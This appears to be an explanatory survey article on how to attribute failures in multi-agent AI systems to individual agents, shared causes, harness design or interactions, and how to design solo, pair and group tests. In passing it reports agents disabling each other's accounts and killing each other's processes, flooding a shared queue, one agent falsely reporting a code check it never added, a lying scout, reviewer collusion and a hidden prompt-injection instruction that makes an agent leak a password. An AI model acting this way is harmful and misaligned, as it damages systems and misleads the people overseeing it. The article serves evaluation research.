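# Attributing failures in multi-agent AI systems to individual agents or their interactions

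## Where the cause of a group failure can lie

A multi-agent system is a set of two or more AI agents whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared files, shared resources or joint decisions. An agent here is a model with a role, instructions and tools, which acts in its own context, the text available to it. The model is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In a software team, for example, one agent acts as project manager and splits a job into tasks, and several coding agents write the code. A run is one execution of the system on one task, and the log is its full record. Ordinary software called the harness assigns tasks, passes messages and decides when a run ends.

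*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, put hundreds of agents on a single project. Planners created tasks, workers completed them, and another agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. All the agents in such a team may be copies of one model, but they still form a multi-agent system because they act separately and affect one another.

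The software team fails if its program does not work. It also fails if the program works but an agent wiped a customer's database, or if the team used up its computing budget and accomplished little. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with this kind of waste, in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. A "40% failure rate" has no meaning without a criterion for failure, so the evaluator has to write one down before counting anything.

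Once a team has failed, people tend to ask which agent did it. That question already assumes that the answer is an agent.

### Four places to look

An individual defect is a fault that an agent shows regardless of its partners, even when it works alone. Lin found that, of two older models, Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts on very long jobs, while GPT-5.2 kept its focus. A planner that stops early will stall a whole project, but it would presumably also stop early when working alone, and the fix is to replace the agent.

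An interaction effect is the part of a group's failure rate that remains after adding up the separate effects of its members. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. On a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind, the pair blocked it in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Either rule works well where everybody follows it. However, Hammond and colleagues report only these two pairings, so their results don't show whether the extra training also made each model a worse driver with any partner.

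A group failure has a common cause when several agents share a flaw or an input and fail in the same way without influencing one another. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The agents' shared model, instructions and situation explain this better than imitation does.

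Shared errors are easier to measure in forecasting, because evaluators can compare agents' errors question by question. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of same-model agents had a correlation of 0.679 even when each agent ran alone, so contact between them cannot explain it. By a standard formula, N agents whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, which is about 1.4 for ten agents at 0.679. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, and a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. The market's figure had a margin of error of 5.2 points, so the safe reading is that the nine extra agents didn't improve accuracy, rather than that they reduced it.

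Mixing models from different companies helps, but less than one might hope. Across model families, the same experiment found a correlation of 0.396, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Plain question answering doesn't have this problem, yet *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers still pick the identical wrong answer more often than chance would produce. In practice, this means that backup agents fail on the same inputs as the agents they back up, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed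 LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls "monoculture collapse".

The cause can also lie outside the agents, in the design of the harness or the task. Cursor's first harness gave all agents equal status and let them claim tasks through a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same one. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the throughput of two or three. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a clearer case at Anthropic. Sixteen agents worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel is one giant task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' fixes. Carlini kept the same agents and wrote a new test harness that compiled most of the kernel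 with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler. Each agent then met different bugs in different files, and they could make progress in parallel again.

A single failure can have causes in several of these places. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to move the same program to a new programming language, but named a different language to each copy and told none of them about the others. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that killed each other's processes in a loop. The contradictory orders were one cause, since compatible orders would have given the agents no reason to fight. The model was also a cause, because under the same orders 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An evaluator who stops at the first cause found will often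 miss another that is easier to fix.

Hammond and colleagues instead sort failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where their designers wanted them to compete or to check one another. The researchers deliberately leave out risks that a single AI system would pose in much the same way, and they treat failures from incompetence or vulnerability separately. Their categories describe a failure but don't identify its cause. The driving models and Carlini's agents both miscoordinated, for example, but the first did so because of their training and the second because of how the task was structured.

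### What interaction contributes

A failure in a team may have nothing to do with teamwork. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, separates four roles that interaction can play in an attack. The same scheme applies to ordinary failures. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page that one of the coding agents reads.

- The effect is *inherited* if the agent obeys the hidden text and leaks a password, and would have done just the same working alone.
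- It is *interaction-amplified* if the agent could have done some damage alone, but in the team it passes the instruction on to a colleague with permission to change the live product. Interaction can raise a failure's likelihood, reach, persistence, privilege or impact.
- It is *composition-induced* if it appears only in combination. The attacker might split the instruction into harmless-looking fragments, which different agents pick up and the manager agent joins. (Ordinary software has the same trouble: Carlini had to hunt for pairs of files that failed together but worked independently.)
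- It is *structurally multi-agent* if the very property at stake is a relation between agents. When two reviewers are supposed to approve code independently and secretly coordinate their approvals, the thing that breaks is their independence.

Researchers can test directly whether a failure is inherited, amplified or composition-induced by removing the relation between the agents and running the task again. An inherited failure stays about the same, an amplified one shrinks, and a composition-induced one disappears. Many of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited lack the comparison their claims need.

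Removing an agent does not help explain effects that require more than one agent. If an evaluator removes one of two colluding reviewers, the collusion ends by definition, whatever the remaining reviewer is disposed to do, so the evaluator learns nothing about its cause. The evaluator has to keep both reviewers and their joint decision and vary something else, such as the model or the rules for exchanging messages.

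The removal test also cannot show whether one coding agent has a flaw or all of them do. If they all share it, each will fail alone too, and the failure will look inherited. That result correctly rules out the interaction as the cause.

### A pair of agents, worked through

Removing a relation gives a yes-or-no answer. An evaluator can measure the size of an interaction effect by swapping agents in and out of a pair. This example uses two agents, A and B, and a reference agent whose behaviour the evaluator knows well and keeps fixed. The figures are invented, and each is the share of runs that fail.

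| | Partner: reference agent | Partner: agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference agent** | 5% | 8% |
| **Agent A** | 7% | 40% |

Two reference agents together fail in 5% of runs. Putting A in one slot adds 2 points, and putting B in the other adds 3. If those separate effects simply added up, A and B together would fail in 5 + 2 + 3 = 10% of runs. They fail in 40%. The excess of 30 points is the interaction contrast, a measure that epidemiologists use for pairs of risk factors. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, write it as

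p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 40 − 7 − 8 + 5 = 30,

where the first index marks whether A is present and the second whether B is. The 5 goes back in at the end because subtracting 7 and 8 takes the background rate away twice.

As *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* (2024) explains, the contrast is also a difference between two differences. Bringing in B raises the failure rate by 3 points when the partner is the reference agent and by 33 when the partner is A, and 33 − 3 = 30. Doing the same for A gives 32 − 2, which is also 30. Because the result is the same either way, the contrast describes the pair and gives no basis for assigning the 30 points to A or to B. A related measure in *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* (2024), the attributable proportion, divides the contrast by the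 joint effect, which is the change in risk between having neither factor and having both. Here the joint effect is 40 − 5 = 35 points, and 30/35 is about 86%, so most of the rise above the background rate is associated with the combination.

Walter and Belo warn that whether a pair fails more often than expected can depend on whether the agents' separate effects are assumed to add or multiply. A multiplies the background failure rate by 1.4 and B by 1.6, which predicts 11.2% for the pair, and 40% is far above that as well. When the separate effects are larger, the two scales can give opposite results. Suppose the reference pair fails in 5% of runs, A and B in 20% each with a reference partner, and the two together in 50%. That is worse than the 35% predicted by adding but better than the 80% predicted by multiplying. The additive scale is usually more useful to an evaluator because it counts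 extra failed runs, but anyone claiming an "interaction" should always state the scale.

It should also have enough runs. Walter and Belo note that trials of this design are often too small to detect interactions. With 40 runs in each of the four cells, the number Hammond and colleagues ran per pairing, the 30-point contrast would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points, which is small enough to distinguish the contrast from zero but too large to estimate its size precisely.

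A solid 30-point contrast would show that A and B fail together far more than their records with a reference partner predict, but not that either agent influenced the other. Suppose A writes code and B reviews it, and both misread the same date format. The reference reviewer catches A's mistake, and the reference coder never makes it, so the trouble appears only when A and B work together. The large contrast would then come from a common cause. A harness flaw can cancel out of the calculation. If it adds 10 points to all four cells, the sum becomes 50 − 17 − 18 + 15, which is still 30.

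### Cause, blame and liability

The causes discussed so far are things that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. Blame is different because it depends on what an agent could know and what its role required. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a listener agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody had told the listener that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Both the lies and the weaker listeners' trust caused wrong turns, since a warier listener made fewer of them, but most people would blame the liar. Arithmetic cannot settle who is to blame. The Shapley value, for instance, gives each member of a group its average marginal contribution to an effect, but doesn't account for what that member ought to have done.

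Legal liability is narrower again, and it falls on people and companies rather than on agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that liability often requires somebody to have owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, so nobody may be liable for a harm that neither developer nor user could reasonably have expected. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan considers a case in which three companies' agents hand work to one another and cause harm only in combination. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle how to divide liability among the three companies. Courts could treat them as joint wrongdoers, but to apportion fault they would need a record of what passed between the agents at each handoff. Srinivasan writes that most multi-agent systems do not keep one.

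## Whether to test agents alone first

Testing agents alone can reveal a defect in one agent or a flaw that several share, but it cannot directly reveal an interaction effect. How much an evaluator should rely on solo tests therefore depends on how often teams fail at tasks their members can do alone. Several studies have measured this by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams.

### What a solo score is for

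Testing an agent alone usually takes less compute than running a conversation, where agents must reread all the earlier messages each time a new one is added. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if messages have K tokens (words or pieces of words) and the conversation lasts T turns, the average input is K(T − 1)/2 tokens per turn. Fifty turns of 200-token messages therefore require about 245,000 input tokens, while a single agent can often finish the same small task in one or two calls. A solo run also produces only one agent's log to read.

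Solo runs also show which tasks an agent can't solve even by itself. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 current models on 240 tasks drawn from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems. Working alone with all the facts, GPT-6 Astra solved 238 of them and gpt-oss-120b solved 129. If gpt-oss-120b had been tested only in a team, its failures on the other 111 would have looked like bad teamwork. Wu and colleagues therefore score a model as a teammate only on the tasks it has solved alone.

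That filter is reliable only if the solo test is. Suppose a model solves a task in 70% of solo attempts. It will probably pass a single solo test, then fail about 30% of team runs even if its partners have no effect. Wu and colleagues run each task solo only once, so some of the losses they measure in teams may be due to chance. Repeating the solo runs and comparing success rates would address this.

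A solo score matters most as a single-agent baseline. If a team completes 25% of its tasks, its results alone are not enough to tell whether it consists of weak agents working together well or strong agents working together badly.

### Capable agents in poor teams

Davidson and colleagues had 32 models look for a route through a 6×6 maze in three conditions. In the first, a model saw the whole map. In the second, it saw two copies of the map, each with about half the cells hidden, which together showed everything. In the third, two instances of the model got one copy each and had to talk and agree on every move before making it. The second condition makes the design useful because a model may be bad at combining two maps even without a partner.

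About half the models were nearly perfect with the full map. Splitting the map hurt about a third of the models when they worked alone, and virtually all of them when the parts were divided between two agents. The drop was especially large for distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. Part of the gap may come from the procedure, though, because the solo agent planned a whole route and could then review it, while the pair had to negotiate one step at a time.

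The same thing happens in programming, which is a more realistic test than mazes. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks built from real open-source projects. Each task consists of two features that are compatible but touch related code. In the solo condition, one agent writes both features. In the joint condition, two agents write one each in separate workspaces and can send each other messages. The evaluators then merge their code and run the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the solo rate. Two Qwen models had a smaller gap, but only because they also did badly alone.

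Giving the pairs a messaging tool reduced the number of edits that clashed, but their success rates with and without it were statistically indistinguishable. In one failed run, two agents carefully agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues also tried larger groups on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added a feature, some decline was inevitable because more features had to pass. If features passed independently at the rate the two-agent figure implies (about 83% each), three agents would have succeeded 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual decline was steeper, though 46 tasks is a small sample.

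Later results on the same benchmark suggest that these models can work in pairs. *Relic* (2026) compares a different way of organising the agents with the original set-up, using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. On 47 tasks, one agent alone completed 26, two agents in the original set-up completed 13, and two agents under the new organisation completed 28. The increase from 13 to 28 is too large to be noise, unlike the difference between 26 and 28. The loss from pairing therefore depends on both the model and its harness, so a solo test with a different harness can't predict it.

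Current models do much worse in teams when a teammate causes difficulty. Wu and colleagues ran each task in a team where everybody behaved well and again with a scripted teammate who created a problem, for example by hiding a fact or pushing for a shortcut. On tasks they had solved alone, models succeeded 64.6% to 97.9% of the time in the well-behaved team. The difficult teammate lowered their success rates by another 20 to 47 percentage points. In the negotiation tasks, the leading models found the best split of the resources in every run when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs. They found it in 84% of runs with an ordinary teammate and in 14% with one who threatened to walk away.

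### Rankings and rescues

An evaluator choosing between models may only need to know which is better, and a solo ranking could still be right about that even if every model gets worse in a team. It is a fair guide but not a safe one. From Wu and colleagues' figures, the rank correlation between the number of tasks a model solves alone and its score as a teammate is about 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some models move a long way:

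| Model | Tasks solved alone (of 240) | Solo rank (of 18) | Team score | Team rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 1 | 76.5 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 216 | 7 | 45.8 | 13 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 201 | 13 | 59.9 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 186 | 15 | 65.3 | 5 |

Fable's team score counts only the 186 tasks that Fable solved alone, and this filter could raise the score. To check, Wu and colleagues estimated every model's score on the same set of tasks, and the scores changed little.

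Solo tests can also reject agents that would be useful in a team, because a partner may catch their mistakes. Davidson and colleagues show an exchange in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejects a legal move, then corrects itself after its partner, Grok-3-mini, asks it to check the map. They also found that a single opening message from a strong model, o3, substantially improved the results of two weaker models that then finished the maze by themselves. It's hard to say how often partners rescue an agent that fails alone. Wu and colleagues' scoring can't detect these rescues because it leaves out every task that the model failed alone.

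### A bias that appeared only in groups

In the studies discussed so far, agents performed a task worse together than alone. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) instead found a group preference that was apparently absent in the individual agents.

One study used the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each name a letter. They gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five rounds but isn't told that a larger group exists. In 5,000 to 10,000 trials per model, none of the four models had a detectable preference between Q and M on its first move. Yet over 40 runs with each model, the groups settled on one letter more often than the other.

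In Llama 3.1 70B, the preference for M first appeared on the third move. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move and 48.7% on their second, both consistent with no preference, but 56.3% on their third. Agents that had played M and then Q, failing to match their partner both times, returned to M in 84.8% of cases. Agents that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q in only 45.1% of cases, though the two rates would be equal if the agents were unbiased. Each success with M then made M more likely in later rounds, for that agent and its partners.

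So the bias was in the individual agents after all, but it appeared only after certain histories, which a solo test never produces if it always starts with an empty memory.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The simulation has a built-in rule that favours a word once two agents have matched on it, so agreement is likely from the start. The models may also have learned the game from their training data. When Barrie and Törnberg described the set-up to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models they asked all took the game to be against a single opponent.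 They add that if each pair kept repeating its first success, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree.

The objection is serious if the question is whether AI agents invent conventions spontaneously, but it matters much less for testing. Knowing that this is a coordination game gives no reason to choose M over Q, and the built-in rule treats both letters alike. Even if the lopsided responses came from training data, the solo test would still have missed them.

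Newer experiments by an overlapping team found similar effects. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on eleven pairs of words. Some groups amplified their members' preference, some reversed it, and some developed a preference when their members had none. For one pair of words, Llama agents preferred "straight" individually, but groups of six or more preferred "gay", so testing the agents alone or in pairs would have missed the reversal.

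Their method could also make solo tests more informative. They recorded each model's probability of choosing each word after every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate whole groups. The simulations closely matched groups of live models. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the recorded probabilities to simulate larger populations.

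A separate group of researchers did something similar with opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents the current opinions of everyone in the group and asked which of two positions they supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the answers fitted one curve:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

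Here P is the probability of choosing the first opinion, and m is the group's current balance, from −1 (all for the second) to +1 (all for the first). The model's own bias toward the first opinion is h, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. With invented values of β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks the first opinion 69% of the time, so a solo test would show a clear preference for it. When 90% of the group holds the second opinion, the agent picks the first only 8% of the time. A large group that starts there drifts to about 94% for the second opinion and stays there, even though every member is biased toward the first.

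De Marzo and colleagues used the fitted curves to predict which groups would get stuck like this, and the predictions separated the cases well when they ran the groups. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs were in the region where it can happen. (They call the stuck state "misaligned", but it only means that the group holds the opposite of its usual opinion, which need not be harmful.)

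In these experiments, a solo test could predict the group's behavior if it covered the situations the group would create. This was feasible because an agent with two words and five remembered rounds can have only 4⁵ = 1,024 different full memories. Agents that write to each other in ordinary English can create too many situations to list.

### The argument for testing the assembled system

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude that evaluators should test the system rather than its components. Some failures do not break down into failures of individual agents, so checking each agent separately will miss them. Many also take time to build up, and a test of single questions and answers ends too early to detect them. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling all the agents in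 the configuration they will work in and letting them interact for many rounds in a controlled environment. They also recommend causing faults on purpose, by making an agent unavailable, delaying a reply or corrupting a message, to see whether the system contains the fault or spreads it.

The report bases its argument on analysis rather than new experiments, but the results above support its main claim. I don't think the argument justifies skipping solo tests, because many of the failures the report covers start with a single agent and then spread. The report also acknowledges the difficulties of testing agents together. The number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and simplified simulations may reveal little about real use.

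### When component tests add up

Software engineers have the same problem with programs made of many parts, and one of their solutions is assume-guarantee reasoning. They don't ask whether a component works in general. They ask whether it delivers some guarantee G as long as its surroundings satisfy some assumption A, which they write as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩. The simplest rule for combining two components is:

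if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then M₁ and M₂ together deliver G.

"True" means that M₂ needs no assumption. Suppose one component produces correct invoices if dates arrive as year-month-day, and another always sends dates in that form. Then the two produce correct invoices together, and nobody has to test the combination. If each component relies on the other, the argument may be circular. Engineers avoid this by ordering the guarantees in time, so that each component must meet its guarantee at a given step if the other has met its own at every earlier step.

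Evaluators could use solo tests of AI agents to judge the whole system if they could state each agent's assumptions about its partners and check that the partners satisfy them. In most of the failures in these studies, the partners didn't satisfy them. In one of Davidson and colleagues' mazes, an agent gave positions as (row, column) and its partner read them as (column, row). Both conventions were sensible. Neither agent noticed the mismatch because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both. In a CooperBench run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so. Its partner built on that check, but the check was missing from the merged code. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of them to wrong expectations, where one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as though that work didn't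 exist.

Open-ended language makes such assumptions hard to write down. A date format is easy to specify and check with a program, but "the planner's instructions will be clear and complete" has no exact meaning, because whether an instruction is clear depends on what the reader already knows. Agents also make assumptions that no one gave them, like the order of the coordinates, and an evaluator usually discovers these only when they turn out to be wrong.

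Even a well-stated assumption gives only a statistical guarantee. If a coder succeeds in 90% of runs with good instructions, and the planner gives good instructions in 95%, the pair should succeed in at least 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. But this bound holds only if the coder's 90% was measured on instructions like the ones this planner writes, which may not be the case if the evaluator wrote the test instructions by hand.

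Testing agents alone is much more informative when they interact through narrow interfaces than when they chat freely. Reid and colleagues note that many current business systems pass a task from one agent to the next in a single step, with the full context and sometimes in a fixed format, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Khatua and colleagues suggest that coding agents paste the exact function signature they have agreed on, so that a partner can check a promise without seeing the other agent's workspace.

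### The number of combinations

If solo tests are not enough, testing every combination is not a practical alternative, even for ten agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 groups of any size, counting single agents. At 50 runs each, testing them all would take 51,150 runs.

Which agent speaks first can also matter. When Davidson and colleagues paired o3 with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the average score was 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. Testing both orders would turn 45 pairs into 90 ordered pairs. To keep the number manageable, they tested only selected pairs of different models.

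In practice, many combinations of agents are pointless to test. A reviewer on its own, for example, has nothing to review. If ten agents work in a line and each hands its output to the next, only nine pairs interact directly. If all ten are copies with the same role, only the size of the group matters, so there are ten combinations to test instead of 1,023.

### A practical order

It makes sense to start by testing each agent alone, with the role and tools it will have in the team. The agent should do the task several times with all the facts, and then with the facts split up as they will be in the team. If messages from partners matter, the evaluator can also write some by hand, including misleading ones. A high pass rate rules out incompetence as the main explanation for a later team failure on those tasks, while a low one may be enough to explain it. Solo testing makes no sense for properties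 that exist only between agents, such as collusion, and an evaluator can skip it for an agent that already has a solo score under the same conditions.

The next step is to test pairs of agents, but only those that will exchange something, and in both orders if either agent could speak first. A failure here shows that the problem can occur without a larger group, which makes it much easier to study. A pass is weaker evidence, as the Llama groups of six show. Pair tests also don't help find problems caused by crowding. The file lock that slowed Cursor's twenty agents might have worked well for two. If the whole team is easy to run, it is reasonable to skip pairs at first and return to them if the team fails.

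The full group should run in its real harness. Reid and colleagues advise starting with few agents and a limited set of permitted actions, and expanding both as confidence grows. If there is money for only one stage, it should be this full-group test, because no earlier stage tests the system people will use. But passing it does not prove that the system is safe, because even if 60 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

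The last step is a trial under realistic conditions, with real tools, ordinary interruptions and limited permissions. Conditions that look irrelevant can change the result. Wu and colleagues gave three leading models the same chances to help a coworker on quiet and busy simulated workdays, and the models took them in 92% of runs on quiet days and 72% on busy ones. A trial can rule out, for the conditions it covers, that the earlier results were due to a tidy test environment. Skipping it is reasonable when a person will check every output before anyone acts on it, since early use then serves as the trial. If a mistake could do irreversible damage, the trial should run on a copy of the real system.

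## Designing group tests that separate the causes

An evaluator cannot tell from a team's failure rate alone which of the causes described in the first section is responsible. To separate the causes, the evaluator has to run the same tasks in a second configuration that differs from the team in a known way. This is hard because changing one thing about a group of agents usually changes others. The table lists the main configurations to compare with an ordinary team whose agents can talk.

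| Comparison | What a difference can show | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| One agent doing all the work for one user | Whether the model can do the task at all | There are no partners and no competing users |
| One agent serving all the users | What splitting the work between agents costs | The single agent sees everything and decides everything |
| A team whose agents cannot send messages | What messages add or cost | Agents may still communicate through shared files |
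| The same team with one partner swapped | How much depends on that partner | The new partner may be better in general or only a better match |
| The same team with one relation removed | Whether the failure passes through that relation | The agents also lose the information it carried |
| The same inputs, grouped differently | Whether the combination of agents matters | Nothing about the individual agents |

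### Single agents, silent teams and talking teams

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared several of these configurations in 77 scenarios with up to five models. The scenarios span four environments, where agents share a token budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code before a release. Each person's request is easy for a current model, but the requests compete, so somebody has to give way. In a team, each person has their own agent, while a *coordinator* is a single agent that serves everyone.

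In the token-budget task, between 4 and 16 researchers leave jobs to run overnight. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs her results for a launch decision on Monday, while Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the value the best possible plan would achieve.

| Model | Coordinator | Talking team | Silent team |
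|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Comparing silent and talking teams isolates the effect of messaging fairly well, because both have the same agents, requests and budget, and only the talking team has tools for finding and messaging other agents. Messaging therefore adds about 23 points to Opus 5's score.

Two differences could explain the 34-point gap between the talking team and the coordinator. The coordinator reads all the requests in its opening message, so it knows without asking that Rosa can wait. It also makes every decision itself, whereas the team's agents must agree on a plan. Their instructions differ too, since the coordinator is told to do its best for everyone and each team agent hears only from its own user. An evaluator could separate the first two causes by showing every team agent all the requests while letting each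 decide for itself. Missing information would explain the gap if the team then scored near 64%, and divided decisions would explain it if the score stayed near 30%. The budget experiments did not include such a team.

The experiment included a solo agent working for a single user who owns all 92 jobs in the scenario. This agent has the same work and information as the coordinator but doesn't have to weigh one person's needs against another's. With 8 or 16 users, talking teams scored below both the solo agent and the coordinator, so competing requests from several users can't explain the teams' losses by themselves.

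Paliskara and colleagues also added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directs the others. Every version of the lead improved the team's score. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, the led teams beat the coordinator, a single agent, when there were 4 or 8 users. That advantage may come from the lead's instructions rather than the team structure, because every lead was told to put the budget "where it does the most good per token" and the coordinator got no such advice. The merge-queue results also suggest that the advice may matter more than the lead. In that test, Opus 5 teams captured 81% of the best plan's value and the coordinator 92%. Teams with a lead and an explicit priority order reached 97%, and Opus 5 agents that knew the order but had no lead did about as well. That last comparison rests on about five runs in each of three scenarios.

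### A clinic where new instructions closed the gap

In the clinic, urgent patients phone a practice that is already full. Each caller has their own agent, so a team has 17 to 52 agents. An agent succeeds if it books the urgent patient by the deadline and finds a new appointment for any routine patient it displaces.

This environment has a built-in test for missing information. In half of the 24 scenarios, each patient gives all the relevant facts in one call. In the other half, the facts arrive over two to five calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin phones to postpone a routine test. Later his daughter phones a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put her father on an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. If scattered information is what hurts teams, they should trail the coordinator by much more in the scattered scenarios.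 The gaps below, in percentage points, are based on figures from Paliskara and colleagues.

| Model | Gap, facts together | Gap, facts scattered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4.0 | 35.7 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.3 | 25.3 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 14.8 | 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.2 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.6 | 8.4 | −1.2 |

Scattering accounts for nearly all of the gap for the two GPT models, but very little of it for Opus 5. For 80% of the scattered patients that Opus 5 teams failed, at least one agent had collected every relevant fact by the end. The agents booked these patients on a later day more often than they moved a routine appointment.

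The researchers then gave each team agent new instructions, and Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The agents kept the same model, tools and message channels, so dividing the clinic's work between them did not make the failures inevitable. The immediate cause was how agents handled a patient they were already dealing with.

The experiment tested three of the four combinations of arrangement (team or coordinator) and instructions (old or new), leaving out the coordinator with new instructions. The result therefore doesn't show that the cause was peculiar to teams. If the coordinator would also have improved to about 95%, then the old failures came largely from a habit of the model that lowers its success rate in either arrangement, which is an individual defect that all the copies share. If the coordinator would have stayed at 84%, the new instructions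 fixed a problem that occurs only in teams. Testing the missing combination would have taken 240 more runs per model at the ten runs per scenario that the researchers used.

The instructions also came in three bundles, all of which required agents to look for a routine appointment they could move before putting a patient off. With Opus 5, all three bundles reached success rates of 93.8% to 95.4%. This shared rule is the most likely reason for the improvement, but no run used it alone. For Sonnet 5, one comparison isolates a single rule. Replacing "look once, then act" with "act on what you hear", which covers news about a patient from another caller, raised success from 82.9% to 91.8%. That fits the table above, where scattered facts reduced Sonnet 5's success more than Opus 5's.

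Opus 5 teams did worse in the clinic with direct messages than without them. The silent teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases and the talking teams in 69.5%, a difference of 11.5 points with a 95% interval of 9 to 14. However, the silent agents could still read one another's notes on patient records and see the shared calendar, so the comparison measures the effect of direct messages, not of communication as a whole. Before calling a team silent, an evaluator should list every file, calendar and log through which one agent's work can reach another.

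The choice of scenarios can also bias a comparison. Paliskara and colleagues screened the clinic scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80% success. This guards against impossible tasks but leaves out tasks that are hard for a single agent and that a team might handle better, so the average gap may be wider than in an unscreened set. A program that checks whether a solution exists would be a more neutral filter.

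### Swapping one partner

Partner swapping comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Agents that train together can become so used to one another that they fail with other partners, and a high team score is then little guide to any one of them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) addressed this with a suite of games. Developers may train their agents as much as they like on a game's *substrate*, meaning its rules and layout. The test then adds a *background population* of players that the agents have never met, so a poor result points to unfamiliar partners rather than an unfamiliar game. An early finding was that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with new situations than agents trained to maximise their own.

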